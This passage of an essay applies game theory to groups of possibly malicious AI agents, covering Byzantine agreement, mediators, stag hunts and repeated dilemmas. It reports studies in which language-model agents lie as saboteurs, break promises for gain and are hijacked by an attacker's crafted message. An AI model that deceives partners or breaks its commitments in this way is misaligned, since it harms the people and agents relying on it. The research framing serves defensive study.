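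The loyal generals can reach agreement if the total number of generals is more than three times the number of traitors. Suppose there are four generals, one of whom is a traitor. The commander sends an order to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions it now has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report accurately, so they have the same three versions and reach the same result.

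With signed messages, agreement is possible with any number of traitors, provided nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection. In the three-general case, a treacherous commander who sends conflicting orders has to sign both "attack" and "retreat". The lieutenants show each other what they received, see that the commander signed both orders, and follow a shared fallback rule, such as retreating. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor instead, he can no longer invent an order that the commander never signed.

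Loyal generals can all agree on a bad order. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a sensor gives meaningless readings, their method guarantees only that every processor uses the same meaningless reading. They suggest combining the generals' own observations by majority vote, so that a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split. But if most of the voters are traitors, they can decide the result even when messages are signed. A signature shows only that a message came from the holder of a particular key, and an attacker who takes over an AI agent may well get its key too.

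### Doing without a trusted mediator

This would be simple if the group had a trusted mediator, who could take the commander's order and pass it to everyone. Game theorists and cryptographers have asked when the members can get the same result by talking among themselves. They call this *cheap talk* because the messages aren't binding and have no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

In a 2007 paper, Abraham and colleagues worked out how many saboteurs a group can tolerate when its members send messages in synchronised rounds. They start from a (k,t)-robust equilibrium that exists with a mediator and ask how many players are needed to reproduce it without one. Some of their results need a *punishment strategy*, which the rest of the group can use to leave every player worse off than in the equilibrium. In bargaining, leaving the table would be one. Other results need a broadcast channel, on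 which everyone hears the same message, or cryptography that the players lack the computing power to break. Another option is a public-key infrastructure, a trusted record of which key belongs to whom.

*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) covers systems without synchronised rounds, where a player can't tell whether another is silent or just slow. The last column below gives the smallest sufficient group when k is 2 and t is 3.

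| Number of players | What else the group needs | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4k + 4t | Nothing, not even synchronised rounds | 21 |
| More than 3k + 3t | Synchronised rounds | 16 |
| More than 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a punishment strategy | 14 |
| More than k + 3t | Cryptography | 12 |
| More than 2k + 2t | A broadcast channel | 11 |
| More than k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | 6 |

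The last three rows are approximate in the sense that a player might still gain by deviating, but the designer can make the maximum gain as small as desired.

The threat of punishment lowers the multiplier on k from 3 to 2 but leaves the multiplier on t unchanged, because punishment deters selfish players but not malicious ones. In one of their proofs, Abraham and colleagues treat the selfish player as a Byzantine one "that is afraid of being detected". The group needs more honest members or better tools to withstand malicious players, and by far the most effective tool is a reliable record of who is who.

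But someone has to keep that record. Abraham and colleagues concede that they have partly moved the trust from the mediator to the key infrastructure, though they think people on the internet may find the infrastructure more trustworthy and easier to work with. On a platform for AI agents, the company that runs it could act as the mediator or provide the key infrastructure.

Players below a threshold may still be able to replace the mediator in some games, because the impossibility results only show that there is *some* game in which they can't. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) shows in the same sense that the 4k + 4t threshold can't be improved in general. A more serious limit is that the theorems only preserve robustness the mediator could already provide. In the original bargaining game, a mediator can't stop a saboteur from leaving,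 so talk among the players can't make the strategy of staying immune to sabotage.

### Selfish and malicious members together

Real groups are likely to contain both kinds of troublemaker, and full robustness against both can be impossible. The 2011 review *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern) shows this for any system where sending a message has a cost, however small. Suppose such a system had a (1,1)-robust equilibrium in which the players accomplish anything that requires communication. Some player i must send the first message, to a player j. But j might be a player that never communicates with anybody, in which case i would have done better not to send it. Robustness requires that i could never have done better by acting differently, whichever other player misbehaves and whatever it does, so the equilibrium can't exist, no matter how many players there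 are.

The proof depends on at least one selfish player that would deviate to avoid sending a message. Benign agents that are willing to waste a message don't cause this problem, which is a modest advantage of benevolence.

Aiyer and colleagues got around the problem by assuming that selfish nodes are pessimistic. In their BAR model (named after its three classes of node), a selfish node chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome, even if another action would do better in other cases. Their protocols tolerate up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine nodes in a group of n, or nine in a group of thirty, even if all the others are selfish rather than altruistic.

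The protocols rely on making nodes accountable. A node signs a promise to store a file. If it later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages together are proof of misbehavior that any other node can check. Silence is harder to punish, since an outsider can't tell whether a node failed to answer or its accuser is lying. So each node can refuse service to a partner that fails to send an expected message, and can give extra work to one that answers late. The design also makes different replies use similar resources, so that a node has no reason to send a timeout notice when it could have sent the answer.

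Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service on these principles. It could copy 100 megabytes to ten nodes in under four minutes and guarantee recovery if three of them failed. But they designed it for groups such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory, where a trusted authority decides who can join, and explicitly excluded networks open to anyone. They also assumed that selfish nodes do not collude, and counted any that do as Byzantine.

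Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern warn that, under the weaker guarantee, the selfish nodes' strategy may be "painfully far from a best response" if the malicious nodes don't behave as the selfish ones expected. This is worrying if the selfish nodes are AI agents that can revise their strategies quickly, because they might notice and stop cooperating.

### Survival and cost

Protecting a group against saboteurs can require many more messages and restrict how the group operates. The generals' method without signatures takes 9 messages for four generals and one traitor, 156 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 for ten generals and three traitors. Later protocols need far fewer messages, but protection still has drawbacks. According to the 2011 review by Abraham and colleagues, some systems built to resist selfish nodes make nodes send garbage data so that everyone uses the same bandwidth,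 and cannot let members join or leave while running.

Moscibroda and colleagues introduced the *price of malice* to measure the damage. It compares the best result selfish players can get with and without malicious players present. In the bargaining game, selfish agents get 2 each if no one is malicious. If they know that one member will leave, their best option is to go home with 1 each, so a single saboteur halves their payoff.

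*Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2007) found that malicious traffic in a network can also leave the selfish users better off than they would be without it, an effect called the *windfall of malice*.

Sabotage can sometimes help a group of selfish agents. Suppose twenty agents each have a job that must go through two stages. They can use machine A and then a slow service, or the slow service and then machine B. Each machine takes as many minutes as it has jobs, and the slow service always takes 25. The agents split evenly, so each job takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes. Then somebody adds a link that lets jobs go from A to B. A machine never takes more than 20 minutes, so every agent prefers a machine to the slow service at both stages. All twenty jobs now go through both machines, and each takes 40 minutes. No agent can do better alone, since switching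 back to the slow service for one stage would take 45. A saboteur who cuts the link brings every job back to 35 minutes.

The windfall arises because selfishness had already made the system worse than it needed to be. Benign agents that cared about the total delay would have used the link little or not at all, so they would have gained little from its loss. A saboteur who understood the system would have left the link open and attacked one of the machines instead, so it would be unwise to count on malicious agents to reduce the delay.

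### Language-model agents and the thresholds

The theorems describe players that carry out a procedure correctly. Groups of language-model agents often have no fixed procedure and try to reach agreement by discussion. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well this works. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and no agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent announced a number with a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds had voted to stop, or after fifty rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

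Even without saboteurs, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The agents ran on two small open-weight models, and the success rate was 15.8 per cent with Qwen3-8B and 67.4 per cent with Qwen3-14B. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 per cent of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3 per cent. Telling the larger model in its instructions that malicious agents might be present, when none was, lowered its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent and doubled the time the agents took to agree.

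Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents on the larger model, with 25 runs for each number of saboteurs. Even one saboteur made the success rate collapse. Most failures occurred because the agents ran out of time, and the saboteur rarely got the group to stop on a bad result.

One saboteur among nine agents is well within the classical limit of less than a third, and so are two among ten and three among eleven. These saboteurs were also weaker than Lamport's traitors, because they had to send the same message to everyone, so all the honest agents saw the same list of numbers in the first round. If they had all applied a fixed rule to it, such as taking the median, they would have agreed at once, though the number might occasionally have been the saboteur's. The experiment is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees agreement only if there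 are enough honest members and they follow a suitable procedure. Current frontier models are far more capable than the two in this test and might find such a rule by themselves, but it would be safer to put the rule in ordinary code.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a procedure for questions with a definite right answer. Each agent answers the question, reads its neighbours' answers, and scores them along with its own. It then discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, all of which must score below its own, and revises its answer in light of the rest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the designer expects any agent to have. The network also needs enough links for information to spread even when every agent ignores F neighbours.

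They compared this with an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports in its own answer. Each group had seven agents: four on a strong model, two on a weaker one that made honest mistakes, and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. The results below show the accuracy of the four strong agents before and after discussion, in groups where every agent could talk to every other.

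| Questions | Self-reported confidence | Agents score answers themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense problems | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |

With the earlier method, agents that had been right most of the time did much worse after listening to the group. On the common-sense problems, one boastful liar reduced the strong agents' accuracy to 17 per cent, even though they ran on GPT-5. The new procedure prevented nearly all of this damage. The strong agents still did no better than they did alone, but the weak agents improved from 26 to 34 per cent on the mathematics problems.

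Lee and colleagues count the two weak agents as Byzantine along with the adversary, which makes three out of seven, well over a third. The classical bound doesn't rule out tolerating that many, because it applies to members whose only information is what the others tell them, and an agent that can check an answer has another source. How much this protects the group depends on how well the agent can check, and thirty questions is a small sample.

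Checking messages does not help against an agent that says the right things but does something else. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that plans joint actions, but some members secretly replace their own parts before the plan is carried out. The team sees its plan and the result, but not what each member did. Sun and Wang construct two situations in which the team sees exactly the same results while an attacker behaves mildly. In at least one of them, the team keeps choosing plans that would go badly wrong if the attacker did its worst, and the team cannot tell this from the record. A team with a hidden saboteur may therefore get good results only because the saboteur has not yet tried to do much damage.

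### Copies that fail together

All of these thresholds require somebody to choose t, and people usually justify a small t by arguing that several members are unlikely to go wrong at once. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, and the group can tolerate three such agents. If the chances are independent, the probability of four or more is about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten are copies of one model, and the 5 per cent is the chance that an attacker finds a message that works on that model. Then the attacker controls either all ten or none, and the probability of losing the group is 5 per cent, about fifty times as high. Increasing the group to a hundred agents would make the risk negligible if the chances were independent, but it would still be 5 per cent if all the agents were copies of one model.

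The simultaneous defections in Anthropic's experiment hint at this. Shared weaknesses could also undermine the scoring procedure of Lee and colleagues, because a wrong answer that convinces one copy will probably convince the others. The number t also increases whenever one member turns another agent against the group.

Selfish agents can collude to break the rules. *CoBRA* (2025), a paper on blockchains, criticises models in the BAR tradition for assuming that selfish participants act independently. Where people put up money to earn the right to confirm a blockchain's transactions, they often work in pools. A pool may profit from spending the same coins twice even if no member could profit from trying it alone. Aiyer and colleagues would cautiously count the whole pool as Byzantine, but their guarantee then fails once the pool exceeds a third of the network.

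This objection doesn't invalidate the theorems, which allow the t bad members to coordinate as closely as they like and don't require failures to be independent. The mistake is to count agents when the things that fail are models, operators or shared sources of instructions. If twelve agents are spread evenly over three models and one model fails, four agents fail. Without signatures, a group needs more than twelve agents to tolerate four bad ones. This case is equivalent to the problem of the three generals, with each model acting as one general. If the same twelve agents are spread evenly over four models, one model's failure affects only three agents, which the group can tolerate. That works only if the four models don't share the weakness and no single operator controls agents on more than one of them.

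## Cooperating with a stranger who may be malicious

An agent that meets a stranger once can't rely on a group to outvote a saboteur. Suppose the two agents that swap search results are strangers who will deal with each other only once. The partner is malicious with probability m and otherwise benign. A malicious partner sends junk no matter what the agent does. The agent has to choose whether to cooperate before it knows which kind of partner it has.

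A selfish agent sends junk, as it does in any single round. A benign agent's choice depends on whose payoffs it counts. Cooperation was dominant earlier because the agent counted both agents' payoffs, including the 5 points that a defector takes from its victim. A benign agent has little reason to value a malicious agent's gains, so we assume it counts only the payoffs of benign agents.

If other benign agents cooperate, cooperating produces a total of 6 with a benign partner and 0 with a malicious one. Defecting produces 5 with a benign partner and 1 with a malicious one. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

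6(1 − m) ≥ 5(1 − m) + m,

which simplifies to m ≤ 1/2. Cooperating gains 1 point if the partner is benign and loses 1 if it is malicious, so the agent should cooperate as long as the odds are even or better.

Above that limit, cooperation declines gradually. If other benign agents defect, cooperating with one of them raises the total from 2 to 5, which is worth the risk until m reaches 3/4. Between 1/2 and 3/4, benign agents do best by cooperating some of the time. For example, when m is 3/5, they should cooperate in three meetings out of four.

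The limit of 1/2 assumes that a malicious agent's gains harm nobody else, and it is lower if they do. Suppose each point the agent gains does λ points of harm to other benign agents. Cooperating gives a malicious partner 5 points and defecting gives it 1, so cooperating does 4λ more harm to others than defecting. Counting that harm, the condition becomes 1 − m ≥ m(1 + 4λ), or m ≤ 1/(2 + 4λ).

| Harm per point the malicious agent gains (λ) | Largest m at which benign agents should always cooperate |
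|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 2.4% |

The same stranger may therefore be safe enough to trade weather data with and far too risky to trust with passwords.

A benign agent that knew its partner was malicious would defect, just as a selfish one would. Below the limit, benign agents cooperate with malicious ones only because they can't tell them from other benign agents. If m is 40 per cent and λ is 0, they are right to cooperate every time, and malicious partners exploit them in two meetings out of five.

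### Planning for the worst with some probability

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) extends this kind of calculation to any game with finitely many players and actions. A Nash equilibrium assumes that the partner is rational. A *maximin* strategy maximises the payoff the agent can guarantee itself whatever the partner does, which often means giving up the gains from cooperation. In a safe equilibrium, the agent plays its best response to a partner who, with probability ε, does whatever hurts the agent most, and otherwise plays its own best response. This demands less than t-immunity, because the agent accepts some risk of harm in return for what it can gain from a rational partner.

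Ganzfried illustrates the idea with Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. Swerving is better when the other driver goes straight more than 10 per cent of the time. In the Nash equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves 90 per cent of the time. That remains a good strategy while ε is below 10 per cent, because a rational driver goes straight just often enough to bring the total chance of facing a driver who goes straight to 10 per cent. When ε is above 10 per cent, the agent should always swerve.

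A rational opponent that expects the agent to swerve will always go straight. The agent's expected loss then rises from 0.1 to 1, and most of the benefit goes to opponents that are selfish rather than malicious. Caution about malicious agents can therefore make an agent easier for selfish ones to exploit.

Ganzfried proves that every such game has a safe equilibrium, but finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and no known method does that quickly for all large games. An exact algorithm solved random two-player games with twenty actions per player in under a second on average. Choosing ε is the harder practical problem. When there are more than two players, the definition assumes that each hostile player chooses its most harmful action separately, so it doesn't fully cover an attacker who coordinates several agents.

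### When everyone has to cooperate

As in the bargaining game, a group that needs every member becomes more fragile as it grows. In a stag hunt, for example, suppose everyone gets 10 if they all hunt stag. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3 regardless, and anyone who hunts stag while somebody else hunts hare gets 0. A selfish agent should hunt stag only if the chance P that all the others will do so satisfies 10P ≥ 3, or P ≥ 0.3. If benign members hunt stag, P is again (1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹ in a group of n.

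An agent that counts every benign member's payoff values success at 10n, and hunting hare saves only 3, so P must be at least 3/(10n). The table gives the largest m each kind of agent should accept and compares this with a hunt that succeeds if more than half the group takes part.

| Group size | All must hunt stag, selfish agents | All must hunt stag, benign agents | More than half must hunt stag, selfish agents |
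|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 58% | 64% |
| 20 | 6% | 20% | 56% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 6% | 53% |

A group of 100 that needs every member to cooperate can barely tolerate one malicious member on average, while a group that needs only a majority can tolerate about half its members being malicious. Requiring only a majority instead of everyone helps far more than benevolence does, although benevolence also helps.

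These figures assume that members turn malicious independently. When one malicious member is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone, it is better for failures to coincide. If the other 99 members were copies of one model and an attacker could take over either all of them or none, P would be 1 − m, and even selfish agents could accept an m of 70 per cent.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in stag hunts that succeeded if at least M of the N members hunted stag. Stag hunters received 4 points if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while hare hunters always received 2. The agents chose in turn and could see earlier choices. The researchers' software secretly reversed the choices of corrupted agents, so a decision to hunt stag was recorded and counted as hare. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the hunt succeeded 97 per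 cent of the time with one corrupted agent and 12 per cent with four.

Most of that drop comes directly from the software reversing agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses three of those choices, only two stag hunters remain. With four corrupted agents, the agents' original choices would still have produced a success 78 per cent of the time, so they had lost some confidence but had mostly kept trying. With three of the five corrupted, the honest agents did worse by trying, averaging 1.70 points when they could have had 2 by hunting hare. Liu and colleagues did not run a matching group of five without corruption, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much the first corrupted agent reduced confidence.

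A bigger group can make cooperation safer if the number of cooperators it needs stays fixed. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, give the example of people deciding whether to join an online platform for conversation in a foreign language. One person in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest decide for themselves. Staying out is worth 0.6, and joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows how many people there are. If the expected number is below about 1.07, the rest stay out even if they expect each other to join. If it is above about 6.4, they all join, because those who always join make it likely enough that someone else will be there. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria. The people who never join have the same effect as malicious agents that always withhold cooperation, but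 their effect shrinks as the group grows.

### Doubts about other agents' doubts

The limits for the stag hunt assume that each benign agent is sure the other benign agents will cooperate. Without that certainty, cooperation can collapse even when m is well below the limit.

Two agents with the same payoffs of 10, 3 and 0 can both hunt stag as long as m, the chance that a partner is malicious, is at most 70 per cent and each is certain that a benign partner will hunt stag. But suppose each agent has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of m. An agent whose estimate is just under 70 per cent knows that its partner's is about as likely to be above 70 per cent as below it. A benign partner with an estimate above 70 per cent will hunt hare, so the chance of meeting a partner that hunts stag is only about half of 30 per cent. Hunting stag is then worth about 1.5, less than the 3 from hunting hare,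 so this agent hunts hare too.

That lowers the cutoff, and an agent just below the new cutoff has the same worry, so the cutoff keeps falling until it reaches 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, if a benign partner hunts stag half the time, hunting stag is worth 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 on average, the same as hunting hare. Between 40 and 70 per cent, benign agents can cooperate if they both know m exactly, but even slightly different estimates make cooperation impossible.

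Economists call a game with small private errors of this kind a *global game*. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that in games with two players and two actions, the players end up at the *risk-dominant* equilibrium as the errors in what they observe about the payoffs shrink to zero. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium in which each agent takes the action it would choose if it thought its partner equally likely to take either action. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a best response to a uniform belief. Here, hare is risk-dominant when m is above 40 per cent.

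Cooperation in the original swap of search results doesn't unravel this way if the agents are benign. A benign agent has more reason to cooperate if it doubts that a benign partner will, because cooperating adds 3 points to the total when the partner defects and 1 when the partner cooperates. In the version where junk does damage and costs the victim 4 points, benign agents want to match each other's choices. They can cooperate up to an m of 50 per cent if each is sure that a benign partner will cooperate, but only up to about 29 per cent if each thinks a benign partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

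Theorists disagree about how to extend risk dominance to larger groups, and *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares several rules. The rule of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance, starts from an outside observer's guess about each player. With payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, that guess is a 70 per cent chance of hunting stag. In a group of four that needs everyone, the other three all hunt stag with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34, which is above the required 0.3. In a group of five the probability is 0.24, so the rule selects hare. A rival rule from Werner Güth selects stag whatever the size of the group, which van Damme and Carlsson find somewhat counterintuitive. Risk dominance is therefore a useful warning about large groups, but it gives no agreed limit on their size.

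Even a very small share of malicious agents can make cooperation start to break down, depending on how cautious the benign agents are. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) describe two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. Most countries would prefer that neither did, but any country would build if it expected its rival to. Each country knows only its own cost of building. There is a small chance that a country's cost is so low that it builds whatever its rival does, and such a country corresponds to a malicious agent.

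Suppose each country's cost of building weapons is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, being caught unarmed means a loss of 12, and being the only one to build brings a gain of 0.1. The 1 per cent of countries with costs below 0.1 always build. The risk of facing one of them leads countries with costs up to about 0.22 to build as well, which raises the share to 2.2 per cent. Countries with slightly higher costs then face a bigger risk, and the share rises to 3.6 per cent, then 5.3. By the eighteenth step, every country builds, although hardly any wanted an arms race and each calculated correctly.

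The chain reaches every country if enough countries have costs at or below each possible level. Let F(c) be the share of countries with costs no higher than c, and d the loss from being caught unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, every country builds, however few countries always build. If the condition fails at some cost, and the gain from building alone is small enough, an equilibrium exists in which some countries stay unarmed. Suppose d is 12, 1 per cent of countries always build, and the rest have a cost of 5. The rest then face an expected loss of only 0.12 from being caught unarmed, so they have no reason to start building.

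Knowing the share of malicious agents therefore isn't enough. Agents from many developers, each with a different and undisclosed degree of caution, are closer to the first case. Copies of a single well-understood model are closer to the second, and should trust each other more easily. Baliga and Sjöström also find that the chain can't start if everyone knows one of the two players' preferences.

### What talking can do

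Talking can stop an arms race of this kind, but simple declarations of peace don't work. Every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, so even one that is about to build would declare peace. Baliga and Sjöström construct an equilibrium with two messages, Dove and Hawk. The peaceful majority sends Dove, and so do the countries with the lowest costs of building, including those that always build. The countries in between send Hawk. If both countries send Hawk, neither builds. If one sends Hawk and the other sends Dove, both build. If both send Dove, the peaceful ones stay unarmed.

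The countries in between accept more arms races in return for knowing what their rival will do. Once these countries identify themselves, there is a gap in the range of costs among the remaining Doves, and fear can't spread across it. The probability of an arms race falls from 1 to almost 0 if the countries that always build are rare enough.

In this equilibrium, the malicious countries lie, and their rivals find out too late. Baliga and Sjöström compare them with Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. Talking restores cooperation because it reassures the benign countries about each other, but they still lose badly when they meet a malicious one. Talking does nothing if both countries prefer to build weapons regardless of what the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

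In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different language models play a stag hunt. The models never cooperated without communication, but they cooperated 96.7 per cent of the time when each could broadcast a single word. None of the models was malicious, so the experiment does not show whether communication would help when one is.

Talking was less helpful in a game where agents paid into a shared pot and could pay to punish each other. When the pot multiplied contributions by 1.6, talking raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that announced cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, talking raised the contribution rate to 100 per cent and increased payoffs slightly. In a group of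 four, an equal split of this pot returns each token in full to its contributor, so agents lost nothing by contributing.

Agents often break promises when they gain by it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they and the other players had publicly announced in six one-round games, then let them act in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. They took 73 per cent of opportunities to gain without harming the group, and 38 per cent of opportunities to gain at its expense. But the researchers wrote the promises and told the models to maximise their own payoffs. Shi and colleagues think models would probably also break promises they had made themselves. That is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it.

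### One liar among four

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, added a saboteur to the four-player stag hunt. The payoffs were again 10, 3 and 0, and catching the stag required all four players. In each of five rounds, the players broadcast one word and then chose stag or hare. They could see the full record of earlier rounds. The saboteur was a fixed script that always broadcast "stag" and then chose hare. The main group had one agent each from the Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, and the script replaced a randomly chosen member. Other groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the study covered six model families and 720 games in all. The results below are for the main group, with twenty games per row.

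| Saboteurs | Rounds in which all four hunted stag | Stag choices by the other members | Other members' average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 89% | 8.0 |
| One | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Two | 0% | 43% | 1.7 |
| One that defects half the time | 12% | 61% | 2.4 |

The two zeros were inevitable, because the hunt needs all four players and the script never hunts stag. With one saboteur, the other members chose stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round and 43 per cent in the second, after the lie was exposed. They still chose it 38 per cent of the time in the fifth round, although it earned them nothing and hare would have earned 3.

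After the first betrayal, Mixtral switched to hare for the rest of the game in all thirteen games where it was not the saboteur, and DeepSeek did so in all nineteen of its games. Qwen switched in only two of fifteen games and Llama in three of thirteen. The two models that usually switched earned 2.42 a round, and the two that usually kept cooperating earned 0.45.

El Mir and colleagues call this gap an "alignment tax", theorising that training models to be cooperative may make them exploitable. The experiment only weakly supports that theory. The prompt told every agent that its sole objective was to maximise its own score, so the agents were instructed to be selfish. A benign agent would also have switched to hare, since hunting stag beside a player that always hunts hare helps nobody. The agents that kept hunting stag seem to have misread the evidence. After four rounds of betrayal, a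 Qwen agent hunted stag again, reasoning that "the repeated use of cooperative words might indicate a growing trust".

Continuing to hunt stag is foolish against a constant defector, but it would have worked against the saboteur that defected at random half the time. If the other three had all kept hunting stag, they would have succeeded in half the rounds and averaged 5 points, well above the 3 from hare. They averaged only 2.4, partly because some of them gave up. The saboteur earned 2.6, so it too would have done better by hunting hare every time.

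The models in the main group all date from 2024, and both they and GPT-4o were already old when the study appeared in June 2026. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was recent. It switched permanently in all seventeen of its games in groups of four, but in only eight of fourteen in groups of six. GPT-4o usually switched in groups of four and usually did not in groups of five or six. It also sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. These tendencies depend on the group an agent is in, and they are weak evidence of how current frontier models would respond to a liar.

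El Mir and colleagues also found that cooperation could collapse without a saboteur. They arranged the players in a ring, where each saw only its two neighbours' messages, or in a star, where everyone but the central player saw only the central player's message. When the prompt explained the restriction, all four players hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds in the ring and never in the star. When the restriction applied but the prompt did not mention it, all four hunted stag in 100 per cent of rounds in the ring and 80 per cent in the star.

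The researchers conjecture that agents who know about the restriction worry about what the players they can't see will do. This resembles the unravelling in the global game, and it fits the finding of Berdoz and colleagues that merely warning agents about possible saboteurs made agreement less likely. But the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. The version that explained the restriction included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", while the version that didn't mention it left out the number of players and hid the past actions of players the agent couldn't see. Even when agents could see every message, cooperation was 70 per cent under the first wording and 100 per cent under the second. The first wording invited the agents to doubt each other, which probably caused some of the collapse in the ring and the star.

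## Repeated dealings and who exploits whom

An agent that will meet the same partner again, and can recognise it, can respond to a defection by withholding cooperation later. Suppose the two agents that swap search results do so repeatedly, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both play grim trigger. If they always cooperate, each gets a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

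3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If δ is the chance of another round, selfish agents can keep cooperating as long as another round is at least as likely as not.

Now suppose that a share m of partners always defect and the rest play grim trigger. The agent can't tell which kind it has met until the first round is over. These are its discounted totals when δ is 0.9:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
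|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Agent always defects** | 14 | 10 |

Grim trigger earns 16 points more with a grim-trigger partner and 1 point less with a malicious one. It is therefore at least as good if 16(1 − m) ≥ m, which holds for m up to 16/17, or about 94 per cent. No third strategy does better than both, because the first round reveals the partner's kind, and from then on the best reply is to cooperate with a grim-trigger partner and defect against a malicious one.

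For any prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for exploiting a partner, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. The condition is then

(1 − m)[δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − R)] ≥ m(P − S).

The bracket is the future value of cooperating with a partner that reciprocates, minus the immediate gain from exploiting it. The right-hand side is the expected loss to a malicious partner. It doesn't contain δ, because the agent loses P − S only once, however long the game lasts. With the standard payoffs, the limit is m = (4δ − 2)/(3δ − 1).

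| Discount factor (δ) | Largest m at which selfish agents can cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 94% |

When δ is 0.5, a selfish agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if there are no malicious agents, so even a tiny share of malicious agents makes it defect.

Benign agents can cooperate at higher values of m. If an agent counts both payoffs when its partner is benign, and δ is 0.9, grim trigger yields a combined 60 with such a partner and always defecting yields 23. The agent therefore prefers grim trigger as long as m is below 37/38, or below 5/6 if δ is only 0.5. Repetition helps most where malicious agents use their gains to harm others. If each point they gain does 10 points of harm, a benign agent can risk a one-off deal only if m is at most 2.4 per cent. In repeated dealings with δ at 0.9, it prefers grim trigger to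 always defecting up to an m of 47 per cent, because the malicious partner gets its extra 4 points only once.

These limits depend on recognising the partner. If a malicious agent can return under a new name, every round is a first round.

### A milder punishment

Grim trigger never cooperates again after a partner defects. Tit-for-tat, which won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It loses the same one point to a malicious partner as grim trigger does, but it deters a selfish partner less strongly. A selfish agent can defect for 5, cooperate for 0 in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then go back to earning 3. Over those two rounds it gets 5 instead of 3 + 3δ, so tit-for-tat deters it only if δ is at least 2/3.

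Malicious agents make this weakness worse. An agent can open by defecting, then keep defecting if its partner also defected, or cooperate from then on if its partner cooperated. When δ is 0.9, this strategy earns 29.3 with a tit-for-tat partner, compared with 30 from honest play, and 10 with a malicious partner, compared with 9. It becomes the better strategy once m exceeds 7/17, or about 41 per cent, whereas grim trigger can withstand 94 per cent. Two agents that both use it will defect in the first round, take each other for malicious and never cooperate.

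### Exploiting and being exploited

The next table gives the discounted totals for three kinds of agent, again with a δ of 0.9.

| Agent's strategy | Total with a copy of itself | Total with a malicious partner | Malicious partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Grim trigger or tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 14 |
| Always defects | 10 | 10 | 10 |

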